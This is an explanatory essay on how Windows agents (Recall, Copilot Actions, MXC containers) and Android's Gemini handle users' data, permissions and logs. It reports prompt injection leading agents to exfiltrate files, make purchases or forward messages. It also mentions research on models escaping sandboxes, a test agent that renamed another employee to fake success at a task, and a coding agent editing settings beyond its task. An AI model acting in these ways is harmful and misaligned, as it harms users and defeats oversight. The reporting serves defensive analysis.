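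Software with system privileges can read what is on the device, and the operating system may keep copies even without an AI assistant. iPhones used to save copies of notifications, including those for deleted Signal messages, and the FBI obtained message content from those copies. Apple treated this as a bug and patched it, which *That terrible Signal exploit has been fixed* welcomes, but Recall is designed to keep copies of the screen.

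Some versions of the conclusion are too strong. Udbhav Tiwari, a Signal vice president, and Whittaker gave a talk called *AI Agent, AI Spy* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, in December 2025. In its summary, they wrote that surveillance by the operating system makes end-to-end encryption "effectively useless". Encryption still keeps messages from Signal's own servers, from network operators and from anyone tapping the line, and without it mass interception would be cheap again. The premises support only the claim that encryption alone is no longer enough, even on a device that works as its maker intended.

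#### If processing stays on the device

Knodel and colleagues accept that AI features running on the user's device may be compatible with end-to-end encryption, and they recommend local processing wherever possible. If data leaves the device, they require that no third party be able to see or use it, and that it be used only to fulfil the requests of the user it belongs to.

This answers the part of Whittaker's argument about cloud models, but Recall has always processed its snapshots locally, and Signal blocked it anyway. Signal points out in its post that a local model could still scan a user's files to build an advertising profile.

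#### If access is limited to a request

Meta defended the AI in its own messaging apps more narrowly, telling Nolan that the assistant cannot read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it. Using an assistant limited in this way is similar to asking a friend for advice about a message, and few people think that defeats encryption.

Whittaker answers that an agent with less access can do less, and that one that stops to ask at every step is hardly an agent. In *Velvet Glove Coup*, Learning Library's transcript of the talk, she compares constant confirmations to cookie pop-ups. She is right about the trade-off, but many levels of access are possible between reading one message on request and reading everything all the time. That is the best reply to her argument, provided that the operating system enforces the limit and does not leave it to the model. The reply does not defend Recall,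 which records before anyone asks for anything.

#### If malware could read the messages anyway

Whittaker has made this point herself. When critics complained in July 2024 about how Signal's desktop app stored its encryption key, she replied that neither Signal nor any other app can fully protect against an attacker with full access to the device. The app had kept the key to its message database in a plain text file, so a thief on the same computer could get at Signal messages without Recall. People had pointed out this weakness in 2018. Candid.Technology's *Signal finally fixes the encryption key flaw in the Desktop app* reports that Signal changed how it stores the key after the 2024 complaints.

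Still, Recall would give the thief more, because its archive could keep copies of Signal messages that users had set to disappear. An attacker targeting an agent may need only prompt injection, with no malware on the device.

### Errors over many steps

Whittaker also doubts that agents work well enough to justify the access. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. In the talk she assumed 95% per step and 30 steps, though the restaurant booking had six. Her assumptions give a success rate of about 21%. She went on to speak of 96 failures in 100, which fits a rate of 90% per step.

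| Success per step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The last assumption is the weakest, because agents can check their work and try again. An agent that caught and fixed nine out of ten mistakes would raise its success rate from 95% to 99.5% per step, and from 21% to 86% over 30 steps. The 95% rate is also illustrative, not measured. Whittaker did cite a test by Carnegie Mellon University researchers in which the best models failed 70% of simulated office tasks, but those models were available by 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

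For privacy, the kind of mistake an agent makes matters more than the rate. If it fails to find a free table, the user loses only time. In the Carnegie Mellon test, one agent could not find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename another employee to match. An agent that did something similar with the user's contacts could send Ana's plans to a stranger, who could not be made to unread them. A low error rate is a poor reason to let an agent send messages unchecked if its few errors are in sending messages.

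### The person at the other end

When Ana writes to a friend who uses Recall, Windows has asked only the friend for consent. AdGuard's *Microsoft’s Recall feature is still threat to privacy despite recent tweaks* warns that "secret" messages end up on the other person's computer through Recall. Ana's own Signal settings do not help. Signal's *Screen Security* page explains that the feature stops screenshots only on the device where it is turned on.

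Signal's default therefore protects correspondents as much as the person at the computer. Ana's words are protected on her friend's PC because Signal blocked Recall there without her friend having to do anything. But Ana cannot tell whether her friend has since turned the protection off.

Recipients have always been able to keep letters, show a message to someone else or photograph the screen, and Ana took that risk when she wrote. Recall differs because it saves every message without the friend deciding to keep any particular one, including some the friend would have left alone out of loyalty. It also makes them searchable. If Ana set her message to disappear after a day, Recall's copy remains although neither of them chose to keep it.

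This problem is worse in groups. If one person in a hundred recorded their screen this way, a group of 40 would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted messaging be off by default, and they list group consent as one of the difficulties of asking properly. If everyone had to agree, one member could stop the other 39 from using even a translation tool, but asking only the person who wants the feature gives the others no say in whether it processes their words.

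### What an app or a correspondent may refuse

Signal wants operating system makers to let developers keep AI systems out of sensitive apps. Tiwari and Whittaker ask for an official way to mark an app as sensitive, which would shut agents out by default. They also want users to be able to grant or deny AI access for each app, plain disclosure of what data an assistant uses, and protection for researchers who look for flaws. In the talk, Whittaker went further, saying that agents should be allowed to inspect only apps whose developers have explicitly opted in. She also asked for a readable log, with entries such as "agent captured screen".

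These demands don't settle who prevails when the user consents and the developer refuses. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) sides with the user and argues for a legal right for people to reach their own data with whatever tool they choose. He has an interest in the answer as head of policy at Imbue, which builds agents, but his examples are serious. Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and Salesforce has restricted other companies' search tools from using data in its chat service Slack. If every developer could shut out every agent, a shop could use a privacy setting to prevent price comparison. Chinese apps have already refused an assistant built into a phone.

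Boulos and Whittaker agree more than they seem to, since both distrust large companies that control the software between people and their data. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between agents that serve platforms and agents that act for their users. It is hard to argue that an assistant Microsoft builds into Windows acts for the user merely because it runs on her computer. But an agent she chose herself would also collect Ana's messages if it read the whole chat, so acting for the user does not settle what is owed to the people she corresponds with.

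A reasonable rule would treat background recording differently from a deliberate request. An app like Signal should be able to refuse continuous capture by default, to protect its users and the people who write to them, without breaking screenshots or screen magnifiers, as Brave already can. The user should be able to override that refusal, as she can in both Signal and Brave, and to give a particular message to an assistant she chooses. If developers could block that too, with no override, they would control what she may do with messages she has legitimately received.

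Correspondents can claim less, because they cannot dictate everything a recipient does with their messages. But they can fairly expect that software will not archive their words merely because the recipient once agreed to a general feature, and that a disappearing message will not survive in a copy nobody chose to make. An operating system could meet both expectations without asking Ana anything, by excluding private chats from background recording unless the recipient deliberately includes them.

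## Agents on Windows: separate accounts, folder consent and containers

On 16 October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an agent that performs tasks for the user, whereas Recall only records what she does on her computer. Copilot Actions lets Copilot, the assistant in Windows, open apps and files and then click, type and scroll as a person does. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) lists organising files, booking tickets and sending emails among its uses.

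Conventional Windows programs run with the user's own rights, but Microsoft gave each agent a separate user account.

### A second user on the same PC

The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working on hers. Its account has no administrator rights. Giving one agent access does not give it to the others, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the preview. Windows treats the agent as another user, so testers who tried to shut down their PC during a task could see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC".

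Microsoft describes the agent's view of the user's own desktop as limited, without saying exactly what remains visible. The agent should normally be unable to see a chat open in the user's window. It can open any program installed for all users of the computer, so keeping it out of an app requires installing that app only for particular accounts. It can't access most of the user's personal files, apart from six folders discussed below. But it can read any folder that every account on the PC can read, such as the Public folders. A family that shares scanned documents through Public Documents has therefore also shared them with its agents, probably without realizing it.

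In the October announcement, Microsoft also says that the workspace is "built on recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend". Microsoft would therefore have to fix any flaw that let an agent get out of its workspace and into the user's session. It makes no such promise about protecting Recall from other programs in the user's account.

The setting that controls all this is called "Experimental agentic features". Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported it in a test version of Windows that November. It is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but it is then on for everyone who uses the PC. A parent who wants to try Copilot Actions on a family PC also turns the feature on for the children and for a partner who may never have heard of it.

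Microsoft accurately describes the switch as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own, so turning it off does less than its name suggests. It closes the workspace but does not remove Copilot or stop agents that people install as ordinary programs. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes coding agents that run in the user's own session, where Windows can tag processes to show which ones an agent started. These agents have no separate account, so other limits determine what they can access.

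### Connectors

Reading a screen and clicking through it is a clumsy way to change a setting, so Windows also offers connectors to agents. These are declared actions that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI apps to tools and data. Developers list their connectors in a registry that Windows keeps on the device, and agents check it to see what they can use.

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of the registry with two built-in connectors. One lets agents find, organise and retrieve files through File Explorer. The other lets them change system settings, such as switching from light to dark mode. Microsoft said that when an agent calls a connector, the request passes through a layer of Windows that handles consent, auditing and containment. By default, the connector also runs in a contained session with access only to approved resources,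 which Microsoft presents as a way to limit prompt injection attacks.

Each connector has its own permission for each agent, and the user can allow it always, once or never, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). A user could let Copilot troubleshoot her settings but forbid another agent to access them. This permission is much narrower than the one for folders, and its scope is sensible because the user can tell roughly what she is agreeing to.

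### Six folders, all or none

In October 2025 Microsoft promised that an agent would "only obtain access to resources you explicitly provide permission to", but said in the same announcement that Copilot Actions would have access to some of the user's personal folders during the preview. In the first test version, the main switch let agents read and change files in six folders where many people keep nearly all their personal files: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. An administrator turned on the switch for the whole PC, so other people who used agents on that PC gave them access to their own folders without ever being asked for permission. Anyone who objected had to get the entire feature turned off.

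Microsoft changed this in December 2025. From preview build 26100.7344, each agent has to ask for access to the folders, and the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" on that agent's settings page. Microsoft's support page describes different behaviour in different versions, so this was a change in how agents get access, although TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* presented it as a clarification that they had none by default. It was a clear improvement, but one choice still covers all six folders.

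Suppose a user wants Copilot to sort her holiday photos, which are in a subfolder of Pictures. Her tax returns are in Documents, and a friend's job application is in Downloads. If she agrees when Windows prompts her for access, Copilot can reach the tax returns and the job application as well as the photos. "Ask every time" lets her refuse the next request, but it does not narrow which files Copilot can reach when she agrees. None of the prompt's three choices is read-only, so she cannot let an agent look through her photos without also letting it change them.

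She can get closer to what she wants in a few ways, all of them awkward:

- **Share the folder by hand.** She could choose "Never allow" and then add the agent's account to the Lisbon folder's security settings. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that users can share files with an agent's account as they would with a relative or colleague. The support page does not explain how to do it for one folder, and few home users have ever opened those settings.
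- **Copy the photos to Public Pictures.** Agents can reach that folder without asking. So can everyone else with an account on the PC, and every other agent.
- **Move the private files.** If she keeps her tax returns elsewhere in her user profile, access to the six folders does not include them. This is the easiest method to understand, but she has to find and move everything private before she can safely say yes, and many programs will go on saving new files to Documents.

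The "open" dialog would be a better way to grant access. If the consent prompt opened it on the user's own desktop, where the agent cannot click, she could pick only Lisbon. Agents don't require access to all six folders to be granted together.

### Stated principles and the preview

Microsoft published a list of principles for agents on the same page as these instructions. They are more demanding than the preview.

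| Principle | What the preview offers |
|---|---|
| People can observe an agent's actions and tell them apart from the user's | A separate account for each agent, and an Agent ID for auditing |
| Agents produce logs, and Windows can verify them with a tamper-evident record | Live monitoring, but no instructions for finding a log afterwards |
| Users can review an agent's plan, approve it and monitor its progress | The user can watch and take over, and Copilot Actions may ask before sensitive steps |
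| Access is granular, specific and time-bound | Separate choices for each agent and connector, but six folders at once, and "Allow always" has no end date |
| Agents see sensitive data, such as card details, only in contexts the user has authorised | No separate treatment of a card number that happens to be in one of the six folders |

Most of the principles say what agents or Windows "should" do, and Microsoft said it would add finer controls before a general release, so it would be unfair to read each gap as a broken promise. Microsoft also started with separate accounts, which are the hardest of these protections to add later. They let Windows record that Copilot, not the user, deleted a file, which would be very hard to establish if both used one account.

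The missing log matters more than the other gaps. Microsoft recommends the workspace for work that continues in the background while the user does something else. Because she isn't watching, she needs to be able to find out afterwards which files the agent opened. The Agent ID makes such a record possible, but one that only a company's security team can read doesn't help a home user.

By contrast, one of Microsoft's goals is too strict. It requires users to approve all requests for their data and all actions an agent takes. Applied literally, this would produce a prompt at every click and cause the approval fatigue that Pirch and colleagues describe. The preview's rule that Copilot Actions may ask before important steps is more practical, though it leaves the software to determine which steps are important.

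Microsoft also warns on this page that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* drew attention to the company's advice that only people who understand the security implications should turn the feature on. It is unusual for a company to publish such a warning about its own feature, and Microsoft deserves credit for doing so.

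The separate account limits what a hijacked agent can do. The agent should not be able to see the user's own desktop or read anything in her profile outside the six folders. But if she has allowed access to those folders, it can copy a tax return from Documents and send it to a stranger without crossing any security boundary, because it has permission to read the file.

### A plan for prompts in every program

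The agent workspace controls only the agents that use it. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a broader change called User Transparency and Consent. Windows would show prompts like those on phones whenever any program or agent tried to access files, the camera or the microphone. Microsoft said Windows would also ask before a program installed other software the user had not intended to install, and users could review and withdraw their decisions. A related project, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default allow only properly signed programs, services and drivers to run, though users or administrators could make exceptions.

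For agents, this could matter more than the workspace does, because a prompt from Windows would apply even to a coding agent that the user runs in her own account and whose developer has done nothing about privacy. It would also apply to a program disguised as an agent.

Compatibility makes this difficult, because programs written over several decades were built to open files without requesting permission, and a prompt at the wrong moment can break them. Microsoft promised that well-behaved programs would keep working and that developers would have time to adapt, so the plan is phased and slow. The new camera, microphone and location switches are the closest thing to it so far.

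### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft moved faster with a tool for developers, releasing an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026. MXC can confine an entire agent or only the code that the agent writes and runs. The developer declares which files and network destinations the agent needs, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs, as Microsoft explains in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). As Pirch and colleagues had proposed, the rules are outside the agent's control, so it cannot grant itself more access.

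Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's code, and it may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it should not change those settings. Without a container, the agent might edit them because that seems the quickest way to finish, and take the site down even though nobody involved is malicious. With a container, the agent can read the settings, but any attempt to change them should fail.

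MXC can confine an agent in several ways. The two that Microsoft offered first are process isolation and session isolation.

**Process isolation** runs the agent's code in the user's own session but removes most of its rights. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes the steps, based on the published source code. MXC reads the developer's rules, creates the new process in a suspended state, attaches the restrictions and only then lets it run, so the code never runs unrestricted. The process starts with almost no access and gets what the rules grant. The rules can also block the clipboard and stop the process from sending fake keystrokes to other windows. Microsoft recommends this method for coding agents, which run many short jobs that heavier isolation would slow down.

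**Session isolation** works more like the agent workspace. Windows creates a new account for the agent, shares the listed folders with it one by one, starts a session, runs the program there, and removes the account at the end. The agent has its own clipboard and input devices, and Windows by default denies it access to the user's profile, saved secrets and sign-in. This protects the user but may also block access the agent needs. An agent asked to book the restaurant Ana suggested would probably have no signed-in messaging app, so someone would have to give it her suggestion another way. Microsoft's first version also supported only non-interactive sessions, which ruled out agents that work by clicking through apps.

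Session isolation can share a single folder, which is what the user with the Lisbon photos wanted. But the developer's code requests the folder, and Windows doesn't prompt her to pick it. Holmwood also found that the June version had to filter out requests for whole drives and for the Windows directory, because sharing a folder shares everything inside it. Microsoft's programmers had labelled the filter an "emergency mitigation" and listed several ways around it in a comment.

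Microsoft stated in the preview's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", a much weaker position than the one it had taken on the agent workspace eight months earlier. In June it also listed denied folders and filtering by network host as not yet supported on Windows. Developers therefore could not write a rule such as "Documents, except Taxes", or restrict an agent that needed the internet for one site to that site.

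Microsoft declared MXC generally available at an event on 7 October 2026. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and the open-source agent OpenClaw already supported it, and that Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity would follow. When a container blocks something, the agent can explain that it lacks permission, ask the user or an administrator for it, or look for a safer way to do the task. This is better than failing silently, because people tend to switch off whatever caused a silent failure.

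Stronger isolation is not yet available. In June Microsoft said it was planning small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. It cited research in which language models were getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

MXC's main weakness is that developers choose whether to use it and what access to declare. A developer can declare the whole Documents folder if that is easier. A container also does not stop an agent from misusing the access it has.

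### Company controls and home controls

A company can overrule a developer's choices. Microsoft sells businesses Intune for managing employees' computers, Entra for managing identities and Agent 365 for overseeing agents. With these services, an administrator is supposed to be able to require that agents run in MXC containers, set their limits centrally and see what each one did.

Much of this was still unfinished at the end of 2026. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) had promised a July preview of the link between Agent 365 and MXC. In October the company was still saying that Agent 365's controls for agents on the PC were coming soon, as was the use of Entra to tell an agent's activity from a person's. The Intune rules had reached a private preview by 20 November, according to Nair's *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (2026), and cover only process isolation.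 An administrator can apply them to every known agent that supports MXC or to particular ones, and can set a folder to "deny", "read-only" or "read-write".

Nair gives one reason companies want agents to have separate identities. An employer may block an employee's laptop from company email because the laptop does not meet its security rules. If the employee then asks an agent to fetch something from her inbox, the agent might get around the block. With separate identities, the employer could restrict the employee and the agent independently.

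| Control | Who sets it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | An administrator of the PC, for all its users | Preview (June 2026) |
| Access to the six folders and to each connector | The user, for each agent | Preview (June 2026) |
| Prompts before any program opens personal files | The user | Announced in February 2026, no date |
| MXC containers | The agent's developer | Generally available since October 2026 |
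| Folder rules in Intune | A company administrator | Private preview (November 2026) |
| Separate Entra identity for agents on the PC | A company administrator | "Soon" (October 2026) |

Home users get some protection without configuring anything. Microsoft said in June that its antivirus program, Defender, detects prompt injection for all Windows customers, including consumers. This filter will miss some attacks, though. Home users also benefit when an agent's developer adopts MXC carefully, but they have to trust the developer's list.

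Microsoft has built the control that the user with the holiday photos lacks, a separate choice for each folder with a read-only option, and is testing it with companies. Until it reaches the Settings app, she can imitate it with much older tools. She can create a second standard account on her PC, install an agent there, and share only the Lisbon folder with that account, as read-only if the agent only needs to read the files. She would have to switch accounts to use the agent, and it could still access anything in the Public folders.

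## Gemini on Android: linked apps, screen automation and the activity log

In June 2025 Google emailed Android users about Gemini, the AI assistant that replaces Google Assistant on their phones. The email said that from 7 July Gemini would help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". Gemini Apps Activity was the setting for saving conversations with the assistant. To people who had turned it off for privacy, the email seemed to mean that Gemini would access their messages anyway.

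Google did not explain whether "help you use" meant reading messages or only sending them. It told users they could turn the features off on a settings page but did not say how to find that page, an omission Android Authority criticised in *You're not alone* (2025). When the website asked, Google said the update was "good for users" because they could now send messages, make calls and set timers with the activity setting off.

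### Saving, linking and the assistant itself

The argument was confused because Gemini has separate settings for saving conversations and for linking apps, and turning off either leaves the assistant running.

The activity setting controls what Google saves and may use to train its AI models. Google later renamed it Keep Activity and then, in November 2026, Gemini History. Keep Activity was on by default for adults, and Google deleted saved chats after 18 months unless the user chose another period. A separate page, Connected Apps, controls which apps and services Gemini can work with.

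Until July 2025, turning off the activity setting also disconnected Phone, Messages and WhatsApp from Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google clears the air about that Gemini email* (2025). Anyone who wanted to text a friend by voice through Gemini therefore had to let Google save the conversation and train on it. In July, Google removed that condition for a few basic phone functions, but turning the setting off still disconnected Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Photos.

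One of the remaining links, Device assistance (apparently a new name for Utilities), lets Gemini read and answer notifications.

| Switch | What turning it off stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity, now Gemini History | The list of saved chats, training on future chats, links to Gmail, Maps and similar services | Gemini, its links to Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Device assistance, and storage for 72 hours (about two months under the new policy) |
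| WhatsApp, under Connected Apps | Calls and messages that Gemini makes through WhatsApp | Access to contacts and notifications, if the user has allowed it |
| Notification access for the Google app | Reading messages as they arrive in notifications | Sending messages through linked apps |
| Contacts permission for the Google app | Reading contacts stored only on the phone | Use of contacts synced to the Google account |
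| Screen automation | Operating apps through their screens | Connected Apps |

Several of these switches belong to the Google app because it hosts Gemini, even on phones with a separate Gemini app. A user who wants to block Gemini's access to her contacts therefore has to look for that permission under the Google app.

### What Google's documents bear out

Google states on its help page for the WhatsApp link that Gemini cannot read or summarise the app's message history, or open pictures and recordings in it. The worst fear, that Gemini would read through people's chats, was therefore unfounded. Gemini can read a message only while it is in a notification. If Ana's restaurant suggestion has just arrived, Gemini can read it out and answer, but it cannot search last week's chat for it.

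Notification access still gives Gemini substantial power. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Gemini does not have this access by default, but once the user grants it, it covers Signal as well as WhatsApp. Signal's developers have declined to link the app to Gemini, but the text of its messages can reach Gemini through notifications. EFF could not tell from Google's documentation what the company collects or stores from notifications. Google answered EFF's questions with a general assurance about protecting user data.

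When a user dictates a WhatsApp message to Gemini, Google also receives the text, though the user at least chooses which messages to dictate. WhatsApp encrypts the message on its way to the recipient, but Google already has the text by then, and it acknowledges that it does not itself end-to-end encrypt messages written with Gemini.

Google reassured users in 2025 that, with activity off, chats "are not being reviewed or used to improve our AI models". Most people would take this to mean that nobody at Google would look at them. But Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that even with the setting off, the company uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". The two statements are compatible if "reviewed" in the first meant only "reviewed for training". Android Authority was therefore too generous in concluding that privacy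 "remains protected" with the setting off. EFF more accurately described the limit on using these chats as company policy with no technical barrier behind it.

Users could easily miss that feedback is an exception. If someone with the setting off reports a bad answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from linked apps. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Reporting a wrong opening time could therefore expose an unrelated conversation from that morning.

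Google was right to separate app links from training, and the old arrangement was worse for privacy than many of the complaints acknowledged. But Google handled the transition badly. Some users had turned the activity setting off partly to keep Gemini out of their apps, and Google changed what that choice meant after they had made it. WhatsApp now works with Gemini automatically, subject to the phone's permissions and other settings, unless the user disconnects it. Google could have shown a prompt the first time someone with activity off asked Gemini to send a message.

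The documentation hasn't become much clearer since. Google's page about the activity setting lists only Utilities, Phone and Messages as available with the setting off, while its WhatsApp page includes WhatsApp as well. Turning the setting back on restores Gemini's access to all previously connected apps, so a user who turns it on to look something up in Gmail should check the whole list of connected apps afterwards.

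### From 72 hours to two months

On 16 November 2026 Google again changed how it handles Gemini chats held with history off. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* that these chats would now stay on Google's servers for about two months, roughly 20 times as long as before. The next day, the settings screen still gave the old figure of 72 hours. The longer period also applies to temporary chats, which Gemini offers for conversations that the user does not want saved.

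Google cited safety, saying it was investing in security "as AI systems get smarter", and declined to tell Dellinger more. This could be a sound reason, because it is hard to investigate weeks of misuse with three days of records. But Google has not explained why it needs two months when, as Dellinger notes, OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and Anthropic keeps its equivalent for 30 days by default. Both reserve the right to keep some for longer.

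If someone talks to Gemini every day with history off, Google would previously have held about three days of their conversations at any time, and will now hold about 60. The shortest automatic deletion period with history on is three months, so turning history off now makes only a small difference to how long Google keeps a chat.

A single switch had forced Gemini users to accept training if they wanted to keep their chats. In the same update, Google separated the two settings, so users can keep old chats without contributing them to future models. The new settings were due to reach users worldwide within weeks. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that both history and training were off by default. Сизов (2026), in the more detailed *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, wrote that this applies to people who had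 already turned Keep Activity off, while history stays on for everyone else. Those users can decide about training separately and may want to check how the new switch is set.

### AppFunctions and screen automation

The 2025 app links let Gemini place calls and send messages. In February 2026, Google presented two ways for Gemini to operate apps much more widely.

The first is AppFunctions, Android's system of declared actions. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) compares them to the Model Context Protocol that connectors on Windows use, except that AppFunctions run on the phone instead of a server. In its example, a Galaxy S26 user asks Gemini for pictures of her cat from Samsung's photo app. Gemini picks the right function and shows the photos in the Gemini app, where she can ask it to text them to a friend. Gemini could already use calendar, notes and task apps from several manufacturers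 this way.

The function runs on the phone, but its results do not necessarily stay there. Once the photos are part of a conversation with Gemini, Google's rules for Gemini data apply.

The second way is screen automation, which works with apps whose developers have declared nothing. McCullough promoted it to developers as a way to reach agents "with zero code".

Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* explains why declared actions are usually more efficient. An agent working through the screen has to find each button by trial and error, and the writer often took back control because the agent was too slow. But a slow agent tapping through a visible screen is easier to supervise. AppFunctions, the method that gives developers the most control, lets two apps exchange data in the background, so if Gemini picks the wrong contact, the user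 may see only the result.

Google began screen automation as a beta on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, in selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. These were sensible places to start, since a mistaken food order does little harm. McCullough wrote that Google wanted to reach more users, developers and manufacturers with Android 17. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* still lists only the Galaxy S26 series and three Pixel 10 models, the same two countries, and English. Users must be adults with a personal Google account.

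### How Gemini carries out a task

Suppose the user asks Gemini to order a ride to the restaurant where she is meeting Ana. Gemini first checks whether it can do this through a connected app. If it can't, it uses screen automation, for which Android requires her permission the first time. Gemini may then ask for missing details and show her a plan to confirm or correct.

Gemini opens the ride app in what Google calls a virtual phone environment, a simulated second screen on the same phone. The user can close the chat and do something else while Gemini works there, much as Microsoft's agents work in a separate session on Windows. A notification lets her watch the simulated screen, stop the task or take over.

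Google designed Gemini to hand control to the user for certain steps, such as typing a password, signing in or finalising a payment. Google also aims to have Gemini ask before messaging a driver or changing an address. If the user abandons an order halfway, the items may stay in the cart.

The screen automation permission is broad. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports that, in a test version of Android 16, it let an app "see and interact with other apps' screen content", even in the background. Android placed it among the special permissions that have their own settings pages, and only the Google app could request it. The choices are "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", with "Ask every time" as the default in the test version. That is a good default, but the choice applies to every supported app. A user can't set it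 to allow Gemini to use grocery apps but not ride apps, just as users of Windows agents can't share only one of six folders.

Gemini takes screenshots while it works in an app, and these can include anything visible there. When it orders a ride, they might show the user's home address and earlier destinations. If Keep Activity is on, Google's trained reviewers look at screenshots, which Google also uses to improve its services. Few people ordering a taxi would expect a person to see the screen. Google advises against using the feature for sensitive tasks.

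### The controls Google set out in May 2026

Google announced a larger set of features called Gemini Intelligence in May 2026 and published three principles for it in *Android's Agentic Future*: explicit user control, comprehensive data protection and operational transparency. Google described some of the controls as already working and others as planned.

| Control | What Google wrote in May 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
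|---|---|---|
| Gemini starts automating an app only when told to | In place | Shipped |
| It can access only the apps the user allows | In place | Shipped as one permission for all supported apps |
| It asks before making a purchase | "Designed to" do so | Shipped, with a warning that it can fail |
| The user can watch it work | In place | Shipped |
| A notice stays on screen while it works, and the user cannot dismiss it | In place | Shipped |
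| A switch for each app | "Later this year" | Promised, release unconfirmed |
| A 24-hour history of assistants and the apps they used | "Soon" | Promised, not out at the end of August, release since then unconfirmed |

App automation starts only when the user requests it, which is a real limit and the biggest difference from Recall. Not everything in Gemini Intelligence has this limit. Magic Cue, for example, works in the background and offers suggestions before the user asks. Google relies instead on protected processing of the data and on the user's decision whether to tap a suggestion.

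Google described Gemini as already limited to "the apps you allow it to work in", but said on the same page that switches for individual apps would come later in the year. Until then, Google's list of supported apps mostly determines which ones Gemini can access, and the user can only accept or refuse the whole list. Google also designed Gemini to use only the apps relevant to the task, which helps, but the user doesn't set that limit.

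Confirmation before purchases has a similar weakness. Google warns on its help page that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or do so because of a malicious instruction hidden in an app. It does not explain whether Android blocks the final tap until the user agrees or relies on Gemini to recognise that the tap would buy something. If it relies on Gemini and Gemini misreads the screen, the user might also not be asked. Pirch and colleagues would put the check outside the model for this reason. Google does tell users plainly that they are responsible for what Gemini does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases", which would be easier to accept if they could rely on the confirmation.

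Live view and the permanent notice are the best controls shipped so far. The notice stays visible even if the user has forgotten about the task, and one tap shows her what Gemini is doing. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk, but people delegate tasks so that they can stop paying attention to them, and watching an order from start to finish saves no time. For most tasks, the user will need to check afterwards.

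The data protection principle does little to fill that gap. Google says it protects Magic Cue's background data with isolated processing on the phone and in the cloud, and that outside experts audit key parts of the code. These measures address theft and interference, but what Google itself may do with an automation screenshot still depends on the activity setting.

### What a 24-hour history leaves out

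The planned history would be part of Android's Privacy Dashboard, where users can already see which apps have used the camera, microphone or location. Google promised it would show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used.

Parts of this have appeared in test versions. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new "Agents" page found on 31 August under the phone's privacy controls. According to its description, the page would list agents that can read information or act within apps, apparently including agents from other companies, but the list was empty. The new dashboard and Android Halo, a planned status icon for agents working in the background, were not yet available. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the finished update reached Pixel phones on 10 November. It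 is not clear whether it included a working Agents page.

Even in full, the history as Google described it would answer only a few of the questions a user might have. After the restaurant booking it might show that Gemini had used Messages and a booking app that evening. It need not show:

- whether Gemini read one message from Ana or every message from the past month
- what it wrote to her, or whether it wrote to anyone else
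- which data left the phone, and who received it
- whether the user approved the booking or Gemini went ahead without asking

The gap matters most when something has gone wrong. If text hidden on the restaurant's web page had made Gemini forward private messages to a stranger, the log could show exactly the same entries, Gemini and Messages at about the same time, and the user would have no reason to look further. The entries also last only a day, so someone who learns on Monday that a strange message went out on Friday would find nothing left to check.

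Gemini's activity page fills part of the gap by storing the user's requests and Gemini's answers, but EFF found entries as vague as "Prompted a Communications query". When the activity setting is off, new chats do not appear on the page, although Google still keeps them for about two months. Users who turn the setting off for privacy therefore have the least information with which to check what Gemini did.

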